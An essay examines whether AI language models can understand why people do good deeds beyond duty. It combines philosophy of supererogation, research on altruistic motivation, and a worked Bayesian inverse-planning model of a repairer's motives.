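# Whether AI Systems Can Understand Why People Do More Than Duty Requires

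## The claim that machines cannot understand acts of care

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is morally good but not required, so a person who doesn't do it does nothing wrong. Philosophers, computer scientists, theologians and physicians disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can understand why people do such things.

A repairer who has finished a paid job for an elderly customer might start fixing a loose stair rail in her house as a favour, have to leave it half done, and go back unpaid on Saturday to finish it. Most people could easily explain that he went back because she uses those stairs and might fall. A chatbot can produce the same explanation, but people disagree about whether doing so amounts to understanding why he went back.

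Randall Smith, a theology professor at the University of St. Thomas in Houston, gives the bluntest denial in Catholic World Report's *AI Humans and the Real Limits of Machines* (2026). He writes that because AI has no emotions, it "will not be able to understand beings who do." This assumes that only a being with emotions can understand another being's emotions, which Smith does not argue for. He spends longer on the argument, taken from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and an article by Ragnar Fjelland, that much of what an expert knows is tacit. Experts who try to put this knowledge into rules usually perform worse than when they simply work, and if they cannot state the rules, nobody can enter them into a machine. Smith adds that a machine can still fool people who lack the expertise, as con men do.

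Smith's main illustration is Mark, a repairman who used to fix things in his house. Mark would open up a wall and ask why anyone would have done this. About ten minutes later, he would see that an earlier repairer had built a workaround. Smith uses the story to illustrate tacit knowledge, but it also shows a person explaining a stranger's conduct. Mark had only the work behind the wall to go on. He found the earlier repairer's reason by figuring out what problem the odd arrangement would have solved, and he did not need to share the repairer's feelings. Smith may be right that no machine could match Mark, but that would be a gap in skill, and a machine's lack of emotion does not prove that the gap exists.

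Natasha Chida, who directs the internal medicine residency at the Johns Hopkins Hospital, makes a more careful case in *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine* (2026). She recalls a patient she saw early in medical school. The woman had abdominal pain and constipation, and Chida proposed irritable bowel syndrome. The supervising physician asked the same questions, then stopped and looked at the patient, who was staring at the floor. He gently told her that she seemed worried. The patient said that her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer and that she feared she had it too. "When you care, you get a feel for it," the physician told Chida afterwards. Chida writes that AI tools "can't feel" and cannot decide what deserves attention before any data exist.

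The student in this story also had feelings, and she missed the fear. The physician had known the patient for a long time and had learned how to look, so the story supports the value of practised attention at least as well as the need for emotion. Chida also grants that AI does well with information it is given, including human expressions. Her strongest point is therefore about noticing. Somebody had to see that the stair rail was loose before there was a good deed to explain, and a system that is given the written story doesn't have to do that.

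### What a language model is

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are language models, which developers train to continue text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model represents each token as a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding text, so "bat" may lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. It then assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

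During training, the model receives a penalty at each step equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the average penalty over a very large body of text. Developers then train the model further on curated examples of instructions and good responses, and with rewards based on which answers human raters prefer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a politeness filter to an unchanged model.

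In his argument about tacit knowledge, Smith quotes a passage from Fjelland on expert systems, an older kind of program meant to capture what specialists know. He reads it as showing that nobody can write expertise down as rules. Language models, however, learn regularities from what people have written, including many that no writer stated as a rule. Their developers do not write rules for plumbing or kindness. A defender of Smith could answer that text leaves out the part of a skill that depends on hands and eyes. That is plausible for work on stair rails, but less obvious for the reasons people have for helping each other, since novels, letters and advice columns are full of them.

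The training objective also does not show that the model only repeats what it has read. Keller and Eisenmann point to work by Ameisen and colleagues, who traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first arrived at Texas, then used that to reach Austin. This is a very small piece of reasoning and has nothing to do with kindness, but "it only predicts the next word" does not adequately describe it.

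### Motivating reasons and normative reasons

"Why did he go back?" can be a question about what moved him or about what counted in favour of going. Philosophers call the first a motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which a person acted, and the second a normative reason, a consideration that really counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it.

A reason that favours an act may or may not be the reason someone does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour and may also be what motivates her. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. There is still a good reason for the tax, but she has not acted on it.

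The repairer's case can vary in the same ways. Suppose he went back because he hoped the customer would give him more paid work. The danger on the stairs was still a good reason to go, but it was not his reason. Or suppose he went back for her safety, but her son had mended the rail on Friday and told nobody. The repairer's motive is the same as in the original case, but the rail no longer gives him a good reason to go. His belief that it was still loose explains the trip, which is why many philosophers list explanatory reasons separately. A person can also see two good reasons and act on only one of them. The repairer might know both that she could fall and that she might hire him again, and be moved by her safety alone. An onlooker would see the same visit in each of these cases.

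The encyclopedia's use of "motivating reason" has a consequence for Smith, because on this usage emotions such as jealousy, or here affection, can move people but are not themselves reasons. The reason is whatever the person is responding to, so the repairer's reason is that the customer might fall, and his warmth towards her is part of why that fact moves him. A system could name the fact correctly without any warmth of its own. It is harder to say whether it would then see *why* the fact moved him, because many philosophers think that giving someone's reason makes an act intelligible only if it shows what the person saw in the act. Warren Quinn's well-known example is a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and doesn't think anything counts in favour of doing so. He seems to have no reason for turning them on, so reporting his disposition does not give us one.

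### Three claims in one sentence

With these terms in hand, the sentence "a machine cannot understand why he went back" turns out to carry at least three different claims.

The claim may mean that the machine cannot identify the motive. Given the story, it would get the repairer's motivating reason wrong, or get it right only by luck. This report calls that the motive claim.

Someone might instead accept that the machine can say he went back for her safety, but deny that it sees why her safety was a good reason to give up part of a Saturday. This is the goodness claim, which concerns the normative reason. If it is true, the machine is like an anthropologist who can predict which gifts a village will exchange but has no idea what is good about generosity.

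The last possibility, the indifference claim, is that the machine has both of these abilities but still does not count as understanding, because it feels nothing or because nothing matters to it. Feeling and caring are not quite the same, so a person may argue from the lack of one without the other.

Smith's remark about emotions is most naturally read as an indifference claim, but he concludes from it that AI cannot make wise judgments where these depend on "a sense of what other people need". That conclusion is closer to the motive claim, and it could be false even if machines feel nothing. Chida likewise moves from "can't feel" to what AI tools will fail to pick up. To avoid running such claims together, Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask anyone who makes a claim about it to specify the system,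 the target and the relation. Here the target may be the repairer's motive or the goodness of his act, and the relation may require only a correct explanation or feeling as well.

### Why a correct answer may not show understanding

Two students hand in the standard proof that no fraction equals the square root of 2. The proof assumes that some fraction in lowest terms does, then shows that its top and bottom must both be even, which is a contradiction. Both scripts are perfect, but one student has memorised the proof, while the other can adapt it to the square root of 3 and explain why it fails for the square root of 4. It fails because a number whose square is divisible by 4 need not be divisible by 4, as 2 shows. The examiner could never tell from the scripts alone which student is which, so she has to ask a different question.

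The same goes for the repairer. "He went back because he cared about her safety" is a correct answer, but a system could produce it just by knowing how such stories usually go. The answer should change when the details do. If the customer had already paid for the rail, he was finishing a job he owed her. If he had left his drill on the landing, he may have gone back only to get it. A system that still praises his kindness in every version resembles the student who memorised.

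It is hard to tell whether a model reasons about a moral question or reproduces patterns from its training text. Researchers on machine morality call this the facsimile problem, a term that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Haas and colleagues. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons.

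What the second student plainly has is functional competence: the ability to predict, explain and respond to something correctly over a wide range of cases, whatever produces that ability. The definition leaves open what goes on inside. It is close to what Lin calls functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, which he separates from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. (Some linguists use the phrase more narrowly. In *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025), functional competence means using language to do things in the world, as opposed to mastering its rules and patterns.)

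### What would count as evidence

Tests of functional competence bear on the motive claim. If a model correctly identifies motives and beliefs across many unfamiliar and altered stories, the claim is false for stories of that kind. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and found that GPT-3.5, a model its developer has long since replaced, often failed to adjust its answer. Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many of these errors disappeared once the story stated that a transparent bag lets people see what is inside. So the model had often missed the fact that people can see into a transparent bag. This is a real failure, but it is different from being unable to represent what somebody believes.

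The goodness claim needs different tests, because a model could name every motive correctly and still be unable to say which of them made an act good. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) designed an assessment of this kind of ability. It scores whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them sensibly, attaches reasons to them and reaches a coherent judgment, and whether it recognises when it needs more information. They object that earlier tests used prepackaged scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. This is Chida's worry about noticing in a form that researchers can test, at least in principle. Tests should also check whether a model's stated reasons support its verdicts. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning in AI, cites a review by Snoswell and colleagues, which found that even studies that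 examine models' justifications typically omit this check.

Neither sort of test can refute the indifference claim, which grants that a machine could answer every question correctly. Poor results would not prove it either, since a caring person can misread a motive. Evidence about what happens inside these systems might bear on the claim, but much depends on what "understanding" should mean. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* shows how a definition can decide the matter. If moral competence belongs only to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current models do not have it. A critic can ask why concern should be a condition of understanding rather than a different and perhaps more important thing. Researchers disagree even about cases that involve no emotion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example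 of someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time. Language models can infer the poor opinion behind the praise, but according to the textbook, the field "remains deeply divided" on whether a model that does so understands what it reads.

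## Why people do good things that no duty requires

The idea of a good act that nobody has to do comes from theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the word "supererogation" derives from the Latin for paying out more than is due and first appears in the Latin New Testament, in the parable of the Good Samaritan. Catholic theologians distinguished commandments, which bind everyone, from counsels, such as giving one's possessions to the poor, which a person may decline without sin. Luther and Calvin rejected the distinction because they held that no one can do all that God demands, let alone more. Outside theology the subject drew little attention until 1958, when the philosopher J. O. Urmson published the article "Saints and Heroes".

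### Urmson's soldier

Moral philosophers usually sorted acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden. Urmson described soldiers practising with live grenades. One grenade slips from someone's hand, and a soldier throws himself on it and dies shielding the others. If his act was obligatory, the other soldiers failed in their duty by not getting there first. But calling it merely permitted puts it in the same category as tying his bootlaces. Urmson concluded that theories with only these three categories are "totally inadequate to the facts of morality" (quoted by the philosopher Matthias Brinkmann).

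Archer, in *The Supererogatory and How Not to Accommodate It*, finds two arguments in Urmson's text. If an act is a duty, other people may legitimately demand it, and not even a superior officer could decently have ordered the soldier onto the grenade. Someone who fails in a duty without an excuse also deserves blame, and nobody would blame a soldier for staying where he was. Both arguments rely on a link between duty and what we may demand of each other or blame each other for. John Stuart Mill accepted a link of this kind, and Stephen Darwall has defended one more recently. Dale Dorsey rejects it but wants to keep the category of acts beyond duty, which he redefines as morally outstanding acts that a person is not required to do, all things considered. Archer replies that giving up the link removes the main reason for wanting the category.

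Philosophers disagree about whether small favours belong in the same category as heroism. Chopra, in *Professor Urmson on 'Saints and Heroes'* (1963), defended the old classification, but he reports that Urmson regarded saintly and heroic acts as only the conspicuous examples of going beyond duty. If a supererogatory act is anything good to do but not bad to leave undone, then holding a door qualifies. Some philosophers find that definition too broad and reserve the word for acts of special moral merit. Thirty years later, Urmson wrote that heroism, considerateness and decency were too different from one another to be grouped together. The usual reply is that small favours are as hard as heroism for a theory built on duty to explain, since they too are good and nobody can insist on them.

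Sacrifice alone does not make an act supererogatory either. On Claire Benn's definition, a supererogatory act must help the person at least as much as every permissible alternative that demands no more of the helper, and more than some permissible alternative. The repairer could spend his Saturday standing at the foot of the stairs, ready to catch the customer. Mending the rail would count as supererogatory on this definition, but standing there would not, because it would demand more of him and do her less good.

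Sometimes people do more than duty requires because they notice a need that others miss. Dorsey describes a frail woman struggling with her luggage on an escalator in a crowded station. She may have a claim to help from the crowd, but not from any particular person in it. The person who stops to help has what Dorsey calls a "disposition of attunement", a sensitivity to such situations that most people lack.

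### If going back is best, why is it optional?

Suppose the repairer is morally required only to warn the customer about the rail, though going back to mend it would be better. It also seems plausible that our duties depend on what is best. Archer states this as the principle that if an act is obligatory, no other available act is morally better. Since the repairer could mend the rail, the principle implies that the warning cannot be his duty. If he has any duty here, it must be to do the best thing, which is to go back and mend the rail, so mending it would no longer be supererogatory. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of supererogation and the principle the good-ought tie-up.

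Joseph Raz's solution separates reasons from permissions to disregard them. The danger to the customer is a reason for the repairer to go, and his free Saturday is a reason to stay at home. We can suppose that the danger is the stronger reason. Raz adds a second-level permission not to act on it, based on the repairer's freedom to pursue his own goals. The repairer can therefore stay at home while admitting that the customer's safety matters more than his day off, and if he goes, he acts on the better reason although he was free not to. Critics ask why such a permission should prevail over a stronger reason. David Heyd also objects that Raz's account treats the good act as something from which we are merely exempt, whereas part of the value of a gift lies in the giver's freedom.

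Others reject the tie-up itself, because "ought" can express either a recommendation or an obligation. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is advice, while "you ought to attend the faculty meeting" may state an obligation. We always ought to do the best act in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that any particular person must do it. This seems right to me as an account of how people use the word, but it leaves open where recommendation stops and obligation begins.

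In *Must We Be Perfect?*, Fritts and Miller (2023) accept the good-ought tie-up and deny that any act goes beyond duty. Their view, which they call perfectionism, holds that the best available act is always obligatory, and that when several acts tie for best, we must do one of them. They first survey the main moral theories. For Kant, an act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty, so an act beyond duty could have none. Standard utilitarianism requires us always to produce the best results, so no act can exceed duty. Virtue ethics seems to leave more room for such acts, since Rebecca Stangl has argued that one act can hit the target of a virtue while another would be more virtuous still. Fritts and Miller ask why the target should be wider than the most virtuous act. They grant that each tradition has defenders who make room for acts beyond duty, so their survey shows at most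 that accommodating these acts takes some extra theory.

Perfectionists think that the belief in good acts beyond duty rests mainly on intuition, and they distrust that intuition. People tend to overrate themselves, morally and otherwise, and if most of us fall far short of our duties, we have a motive to lower the standard to what our neighbours manage. Perfectionists also argue that their view is simpler, because it sets duty at the top of the moral scale, while their opponents must draw a line somewhere in the middle and explain why it belongs there.

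One critic asked Fritts and Miller to consider a traveller who carelessly misses a flight and lands at 2 a.m. instead of 8 p.m. The traveller's sister comes to the airport anyway, and she seems to do something better than if she had come at eight. Fritts and Miller agree, because although coming is the best thing she can do at either hour, she sacrifices more by coming at 2 a.m.

That works for the sister who comes, but less well for a sister who stays in bed. Fritts and Miller say that falling short of the best need not be blameworthy, because ignorance, inability or an extreme demand can excuse it. An extreme demand can excuse a soldier who stays clear of the grenade, but not a repairer who spends Saturday reading his newspaper, and most people would still not say that the repairer had done wrong. Small favours may therefore be harder for perfectionists to explain than heroism. Perfectionists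 can reply that this judgement is the lenient intuition they warned about, and the example doesn't rule that out. Both sides can still agree that the visit would be good because the customer might fall, but they disagree about whether that risk obliges the repairer to go.

### Did starting the rail create a duty to finish it?

Unlike the soldier, the repairer had already begun. If he told the customer that he would be back on Saturday, he made a promise. Promises are an odd case in this debate because making one is usually optional but keeping it is not. In Heyd's example, driving someone to the airport in the middle of the night is generous, but a driver who has promised to do it still owes it. Similarly, the repairer could owe the Saturday visit even though the favour as a whole is a gift.

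The repairer might owe the customer something even without a promise. If he took out the old screws on the first visit, he may have left the rail more dangerous than he found it, and then he has to make it safe, though a warning and some tape might be enough. Or the customer may have turned down another repairer because she expected him back. Much the same facts matter in American law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a person who undertakes to protect someone, even for free, can be liable if careless performance increases the danger, or if harm follows because the other person relied on the help. Morality need not match the law, but this rule seems morally sensible. Going back is clearly supererogatory only if the repairer promised nothing, left the rail no worse and gave the customer no reason to count on him.

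### Why heroes say they only did their duty

People who do far more than anyone could ask often say that they had no choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of them describe the act as a duty but would probably deny that they expect the same of everybody. Some of them do have a duty, such as a firefighter who enters a burning house as part of her job, but a passer-by who follows her in does not.

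When a rescuer says he only did his duty, the obvious explanation is modesty, but this leads to a puzzle that the encyclopedia traces to *The heroism paradox* (Archer and Ridge 2015). A rescuer who believes he only did his duty seems at least as virtuous as one who knows he did more, even though the first is wrong about what duty required. Susan Hale, who denies that any act goes beyond duty, thinks he is not wrong.

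Archer (2015), in *Saints, Heroes and Moral Necessity*, offers a different reading of "I had to", based on what Bernard Williams called practical necessity. Given what matters most to them, someone may find it impossible to do anything else. "I couldn't leave her there" then describes the speaker's own commitments and does not imply that everyone has the same duty. Archer thinks this also makes it implausible to see such acts as sacrifices. *Supererogatory Duties and Caregiver Heroic Testimony* objects that the standard readings either portray caregivers as confused or falsely modest, or play down what they give up. It adds a social explanation, suggesting that those who refuse to be heroes may be resisting pressure to be heroic. On any of these readings, "I had to" is poor evidence that the person was following a rule.

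### Concern for the other person

The simplest explanation for why people do more than duty requires is that they want the other person to be safe or well. But watching someone suffer is unpleasant, so a helper may only want to stop feeling bad.

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, C. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1981) separated these motives by varying how easily people could leave without helping. In their first experiment, 44 women students each watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine was plainly distressed, and the experimenter asked each participant whether she would take the remaining shocks herself. If they refused, some participants could leave after two of the ten trials, while others would have to keep watching. The researchers also varied empathy by showing each participant a questionnaire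 in which Elaine's values and interests were either like her own or unlike them. The table gives the share who offered to trade places.

| | Free to leave after two trials | Had to watch all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the participant | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the participant | 91% | 82% |

We would expect someone who only wants to end their own discomfort to leave when leaving is easy. Participants who had little in common with Elaine mostly left, but those who resembled her mostly stayed to help, as they would if they cared what happened to her after they had gone.

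Each group in the experiment had only eleven people, and participants who stopped watching Elaine could still feel guilty about her. Batson spent years testing selfish explanations of this sort. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that the conditions that produce empathy also make people see something of themselves in the other person, in which case helping her is not wholly selfless. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that the participants who felt close to Elaine helped her just to get relief from an unpleasant sight.

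### The satisfaction of giving

Helping can also feel good. The economist James Andreoni called this feeling a "warm glow" and included it in a model of charitable giving in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). He wrote a donor's satisfaction as U(x, G, g), where x is what the donor spends on herself, G is the total the cause receives, and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares only about x and G, while a donor who also enjoys giving cares about g as well.

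The two donors should respond differently to a tax. Suppose each plans to give $30 to a shelter, and the government takes $10 from each and gives it to the shelter. The pure altruist cuts her gift to $20, which keeps her spending and the shelter's income as she planned. The other donor would lose some of her warm glow if she cut her gift that much, so she gives more than $20.

Heather Crumpler and Philip Grossman tested the idea more directly in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (2008). Each participant received $10 and chose a charity. The charity would get $10 in total regardless, because the experimenters gave a dollar less for every dollar the participant gave. A person who cared only about the charity had no reason to give, yet about 57% did, and the average gift was 20% of the $10. Some may have given out of habit or because they thought the experimenters expected it, so warm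 glow may not explain all of the giving.

Enjoying a good deed does not make it selfish. The repairer might be pleased on Saturday evening because the customer is safe, and he probably wouldn't be if he didn't already care about her. A better test of his motive would be to tell him on Friday, before he does the work, that her son had mended the rail. He should be relieved if he wanted her to be safe, but he may be a little disappointed if he wanted to be the one who helped. Many people would probably feel some of both.

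### The pull of an unfinished job

The repairer may also dislike leaving things half done. In the 1920s the psychologist Maria Ovsiankina interrupted people during small tasks and found that they tended to return to them without being told to. Her teacher Kurt Lewin proposed that an intention creates an inner tension that lasts until the person carries it out. Ghibellini and Meier, in *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025), combined results from 21 publications on this tendency, called the Ovsiankina effect, and found that people resumed interrupted tasks about 67% of the time. Leaving out Ovsiankina's own study hardly changed the figure.

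They found no such support for the better-known Zeigarnik effect, the supposed tendency to remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. Across 38 publications, people recalled both about equally well. If the rail drew the repairer back, it was probably not because unfinished jobs are easier to remember.

The 67% figure should be treated with caution. Ghibellini and Meier compare it with a chance rate of 50%, but there is no reason to expect an even split when people can freely choose what to do next. Rates in individual publications ranged from about 36% to 100%. Some experimenters left people alone with the task, while others measured how strongly they resisted the interruption. Ghibellini and Meier call the figure indicative rather than absolute. The tasks were also mostly puzzles, drawings and similar activities, which people could resume with little effort and which helped nobody.

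McGraw and Fiala (1982) told some participants beforehand that they would be paid for taking part, and those participants resumed an interrupted jigsaw noticeably less often than the others. The researchers thought that earning the money had replaced finishing the puzzle as the goal. If so, a repairer who works for free might feel a stronger pull to finish a job than one who is paid.

Even so, this pull resembles the disposition of Quinn's man who turns on radios, in that it doesn't by itself show why going back seemed worthwhile to the repairer. It may help to explain why a half-mended rail bothered him more than one he had never touched. He could feel it and also care about the customer. If he would leave the same job unfinished in an empty house, the pull alone was not enough to make him go back.

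### Acting without deliberation

Some people help without deliberating first. Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, studied recipients of the Carnegie Hero Medal, which goes to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree for someone they are not responsible for. They collected 51 published statements in which medallists described how they decided to act, and online raters scored each one from 1 for fast and intuitive to 7 for slow and reasoned. The medallists' statements averaged 2.61, compared with 2.84 for other people's statements about following their intuition and 6.23 for statements about careful reasoning. Christine Marty, a student who rescued a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

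To check whether the rescuers simply had no time to think, Rand and Epstein asked another group of raters to estimate how long each rescuer had before it would have been too late. The estimate was at least a minute in 36 of the 51 cases, and the rescuers with more time did not sound any more deliberate. But the researchers had only the words that newspapers chose to print, from people recalling a frightening event, and they acknowledge that these may not match what went through the medallists' minds.

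Past experience can also prepare people to act quickly. *Situational awareness and situational heroism*, a study of testimony from the 2019 attack at London Bridge, describes how Frost, one of the men who intervened, had trained himself while growing up in South Africa to override his fear when someone else was in need. Rand and Epstein suggest that, more generally, people learn to help because helping usually benefits them in daily life, and then carry the habit into dangerous situations.

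People who act fast can still act for a reason. Kermit Kubitz fought a man who had stabbed a girl in a bakery, and was stabbed himself. He put it down to instinct, but he also said, "if it were my daughter, you'd do it for me." Knowing that someone decided quickly doesn't tell us whether they acted out of concern, habit or a sense of what people owe each other. The repairer had more time than Kubitz, with until Saturday to think about it.

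### How well people know their own reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may be sincere but wrong about why they acted, so asking someone which of these motives they had may not settle the question. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

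Nisbett and Wilson also discussed Bibb Latané and John Darley's finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. In one experiment, participants heard over an intercom what seemed to be a student having a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear him, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Across their studies, Latané and Darley asked participants in many different ways whether the other people had influenced them, and participants kept saying no.

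Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of what they do, so they infer a plausible cause from common ideas about why people act, much as an observer would. In several studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation named much the same influences as the participants.

Critics think this goes too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the researchers discovered such effects by comparing groups, but each participant saw only one version of the situation and so could not make the comparison. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right about why they chose the stockings. If they worked from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last, they were deciding on perceived quality, and position mattered only because it fixed the order. K. Anders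 Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, and that their reports are inaccurate mainly when researchers ask them afterwards to explain themselves.

The criticism helps show which questions a person can answer about his own motives. The repairer may know that he was thinking about the customer on the stairs when he picked up his tools. He is less likely to know whether he would have gone if he had never started the rail, or if she had been less pleasant to him. A friend who has seen him leave jobs unfinished in other people's houses might judge that better.

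## How a motive can be inferred from a costly act

A friend who judges the repairer's motive from his past conduct works backwards from what he did to what he probably wanted. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) gave this reasoning a mathematical form in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Their opening example is a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may be rushing to her next errand after posting a letter. Inverse planning means choosing between such explanations by asking which goals would have made her movements sensible.

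### From goals to actions and back

The method starts with a model of how people ordinarily plan. Given a goal and a situation, the model assigns a probability to each possible action, on the assumption that people usually pursue their goals efficiently. To infer a goal from an action, the observer estimates how probable the action would be under each candidate goal and weights that estimate by how plausible the goal was beforehand.

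In Baker and colleagues' mazes, a dot moves towards one of three marked goals, with a wall in its way. If the wall is solid, the dot has to go around it to reach either goal A or goal B, so the first part of its route doesn't show which one it is heading for. If the wall has a gap that offers a short cut to B and the dot still goes around, people judge B much less likely, because the dot passed up a shorter route to it.

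The repairer also had other ways to make the customer safe. If her son lived next door and would have mended the rail that afternoon, a repairer who knew this and cared only about her safety could have telephoned him. Going back himself would suggest that he also wanted something else, such as finishing the job or being the one who helped.

### What going back is worth to him

*The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that even young children expect others to choose whatever brings the most reward after subtracting the cost. The calculus is "naïve" because it describes how ordinary people think about choices, and it can be a useful guide even when people do not choose that way. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues) shows how to add concern for someone else. An agent's reward is the other person's expected reward multiplied by a weight, minus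 the cost of the agent's own action. The agent helps if the weight is positive and hinders if it is negative.

For the repairer, we can combine these ideas in one formula:

U = S − C + λB + F

U is how much going back is worth to him. S is what he gains for himself, such as a better reputation, and C is what the trip costs him. B is the benefit to the customer and λ is the weight he gives it, so λ = 0 means her benefit doesn't matter to him and λ = 1 means it matters as much as his own. F is the satisfaction of finishing the job. Neither model has a separate term for F, but Jara-Ettinger and colleagues allow that an action can be rewarding in itself.

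We can measure value in units equal to an hour of his free time. The burden of the trip is 2.2 for him, a mended rail is worth 5.2 to the customer, and he gives her benefit half the weight of his own. If he gains nothing for himself and feels no need to finish, the value of going back is U = −2.2 + 0.5 × 5.2 = 0.4. Staying at home has a value of 0, so going back is slightly better.

People do not always choose the better option, particularly when two options are close in value. The models therefore make the probability of an action proportional to exp(βU), where β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for his goals. If he can only go back or stay at home, the probability of going back is 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). With β = 1 and U = 0.4, that probability is about 0.6. If the customer did not matter to him, U would be −2.2 and the probability would be about 0.1.

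The formula shows why a time-consuming favour can reveal more than a quick one. With S and F at zero, the 2.2-hour trip is worth making only if λ is above about 0.42. A half-hour trip would be worth making even with a λ of 0.1, so we would learn little from it about how much he cares. A refusal reveals more when the favour is quick. Turning down the half-hour trip suggests that he hardly cares, but he could care a fair amount and still turn down the longer one.

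Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found that two-year-olds make a similar allowance for difficulty. The children watched two puppets try to make a toy play music. One succeeded on the first try and the other needed several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children preferred to play with the competent puppet but judged the other one nicer, as we would expect if they understood that helping would have been harder for it.

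A costly act can come from a wish to impress others as well as from care. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) draws on the theory of competitive altruism, which compares costly helping to a peacock's tail. According to this theory, the cost is part of what impresses other people, so an observer inferring the motive also needs to know who was watching.

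### Two occasions and three motives

Suppose an observer thinks the repairer acts from one of three motives. Before seeing any evidence, she assigns prior probabilities of 0.3 to care, 0.4 to reputation and 0.3 to a need to finish. She then learns that he went back while the customer was out, and that the customer will always believe her son mended the rail.

To revise her priors by Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each one by the probability that the motive would have led to what she saw, then divides each product by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives the probability of going back under each motive. Care gives U = 0.4, so a caring repairer goes back with probability 0.6. If F is 2.6 for a repairer who needs to finish, he also goes back with probability 0.6. A repairer who wants a good reputation gains nothing from a visit that nobody will credit to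 him, so his probability is 0.1. The products are 0.18 for care, 0.04 for reputation and 0.18 for the need to finish, which add up to 0.40.

The visit makes reputation a much less likely motive, but it leaves care and the need to finish equally likely, because both made the visit equally probable. To tell those two apart, the observer needs an occasion on which they would lead to different behaviour.

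Some months later, the repairer starts building a shelf for the same customer, again as a favour, and leaves it half built. She then decides to move house and no longer needs it, and he does not go back. Her benefit is now zero, so a caring repairer would stay away with probability 0.9. So would one who wants a good reputation, since nobody would thank him for the shelf. A repairer who needs to finish still has a reason to go back, so he would stay away with probability only 0.4. The observer starts from the probabilities she reached after the first occasion and applies the rule again.

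| | Care | Reputation | Need to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Probability that he goes back unseen | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| After the first occasion | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Probability that he leaves the unneeded shelf | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| After the second occasion | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The second occasion lets the observer distinguish care from the need to finish, which the first could not do. Care is now more than twice as likely, even though the man did no favour this time. Reputation also becomes slightly more likely, because it predicted the same behaviour as care on the second occasion.

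These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If shelves matter less to him than rails, he might leave the shelf with probability 0.8 even if his motive were a need to finish. The final probabilities would then be 0.47 for care and 0.42 for the need to finish. The calculation also assumes that he had a single motive, the same both times. A fuller model would estimate λ, S and F together, since he may have cared about the customer and also wanted to finish.

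### How closely the models match people's judgements

Baker and colleagues tested their models in three experiments with 16, 16 and 23 participants. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, then asked what each alien's goal was in the first two experiments and which route it would take next in the third. They correlated the answers with the predictions of several versions of inverse planning. The best version's correlations were 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement.

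The first two scores are less impressive than they look, because a simple rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, scored 0.96 and 0.91. The third experiment is better evidence, because the same rule scored only 0.54. Participants saw an alien make detours on its way to a goal, then predicted its route from a new starting point. If several detours passed through the same spot, participants inferred that the alien wanted to stop there, as did inverse planning. Like the repairer's observer, participants learned most by comparing what an agent did in different circumstances.

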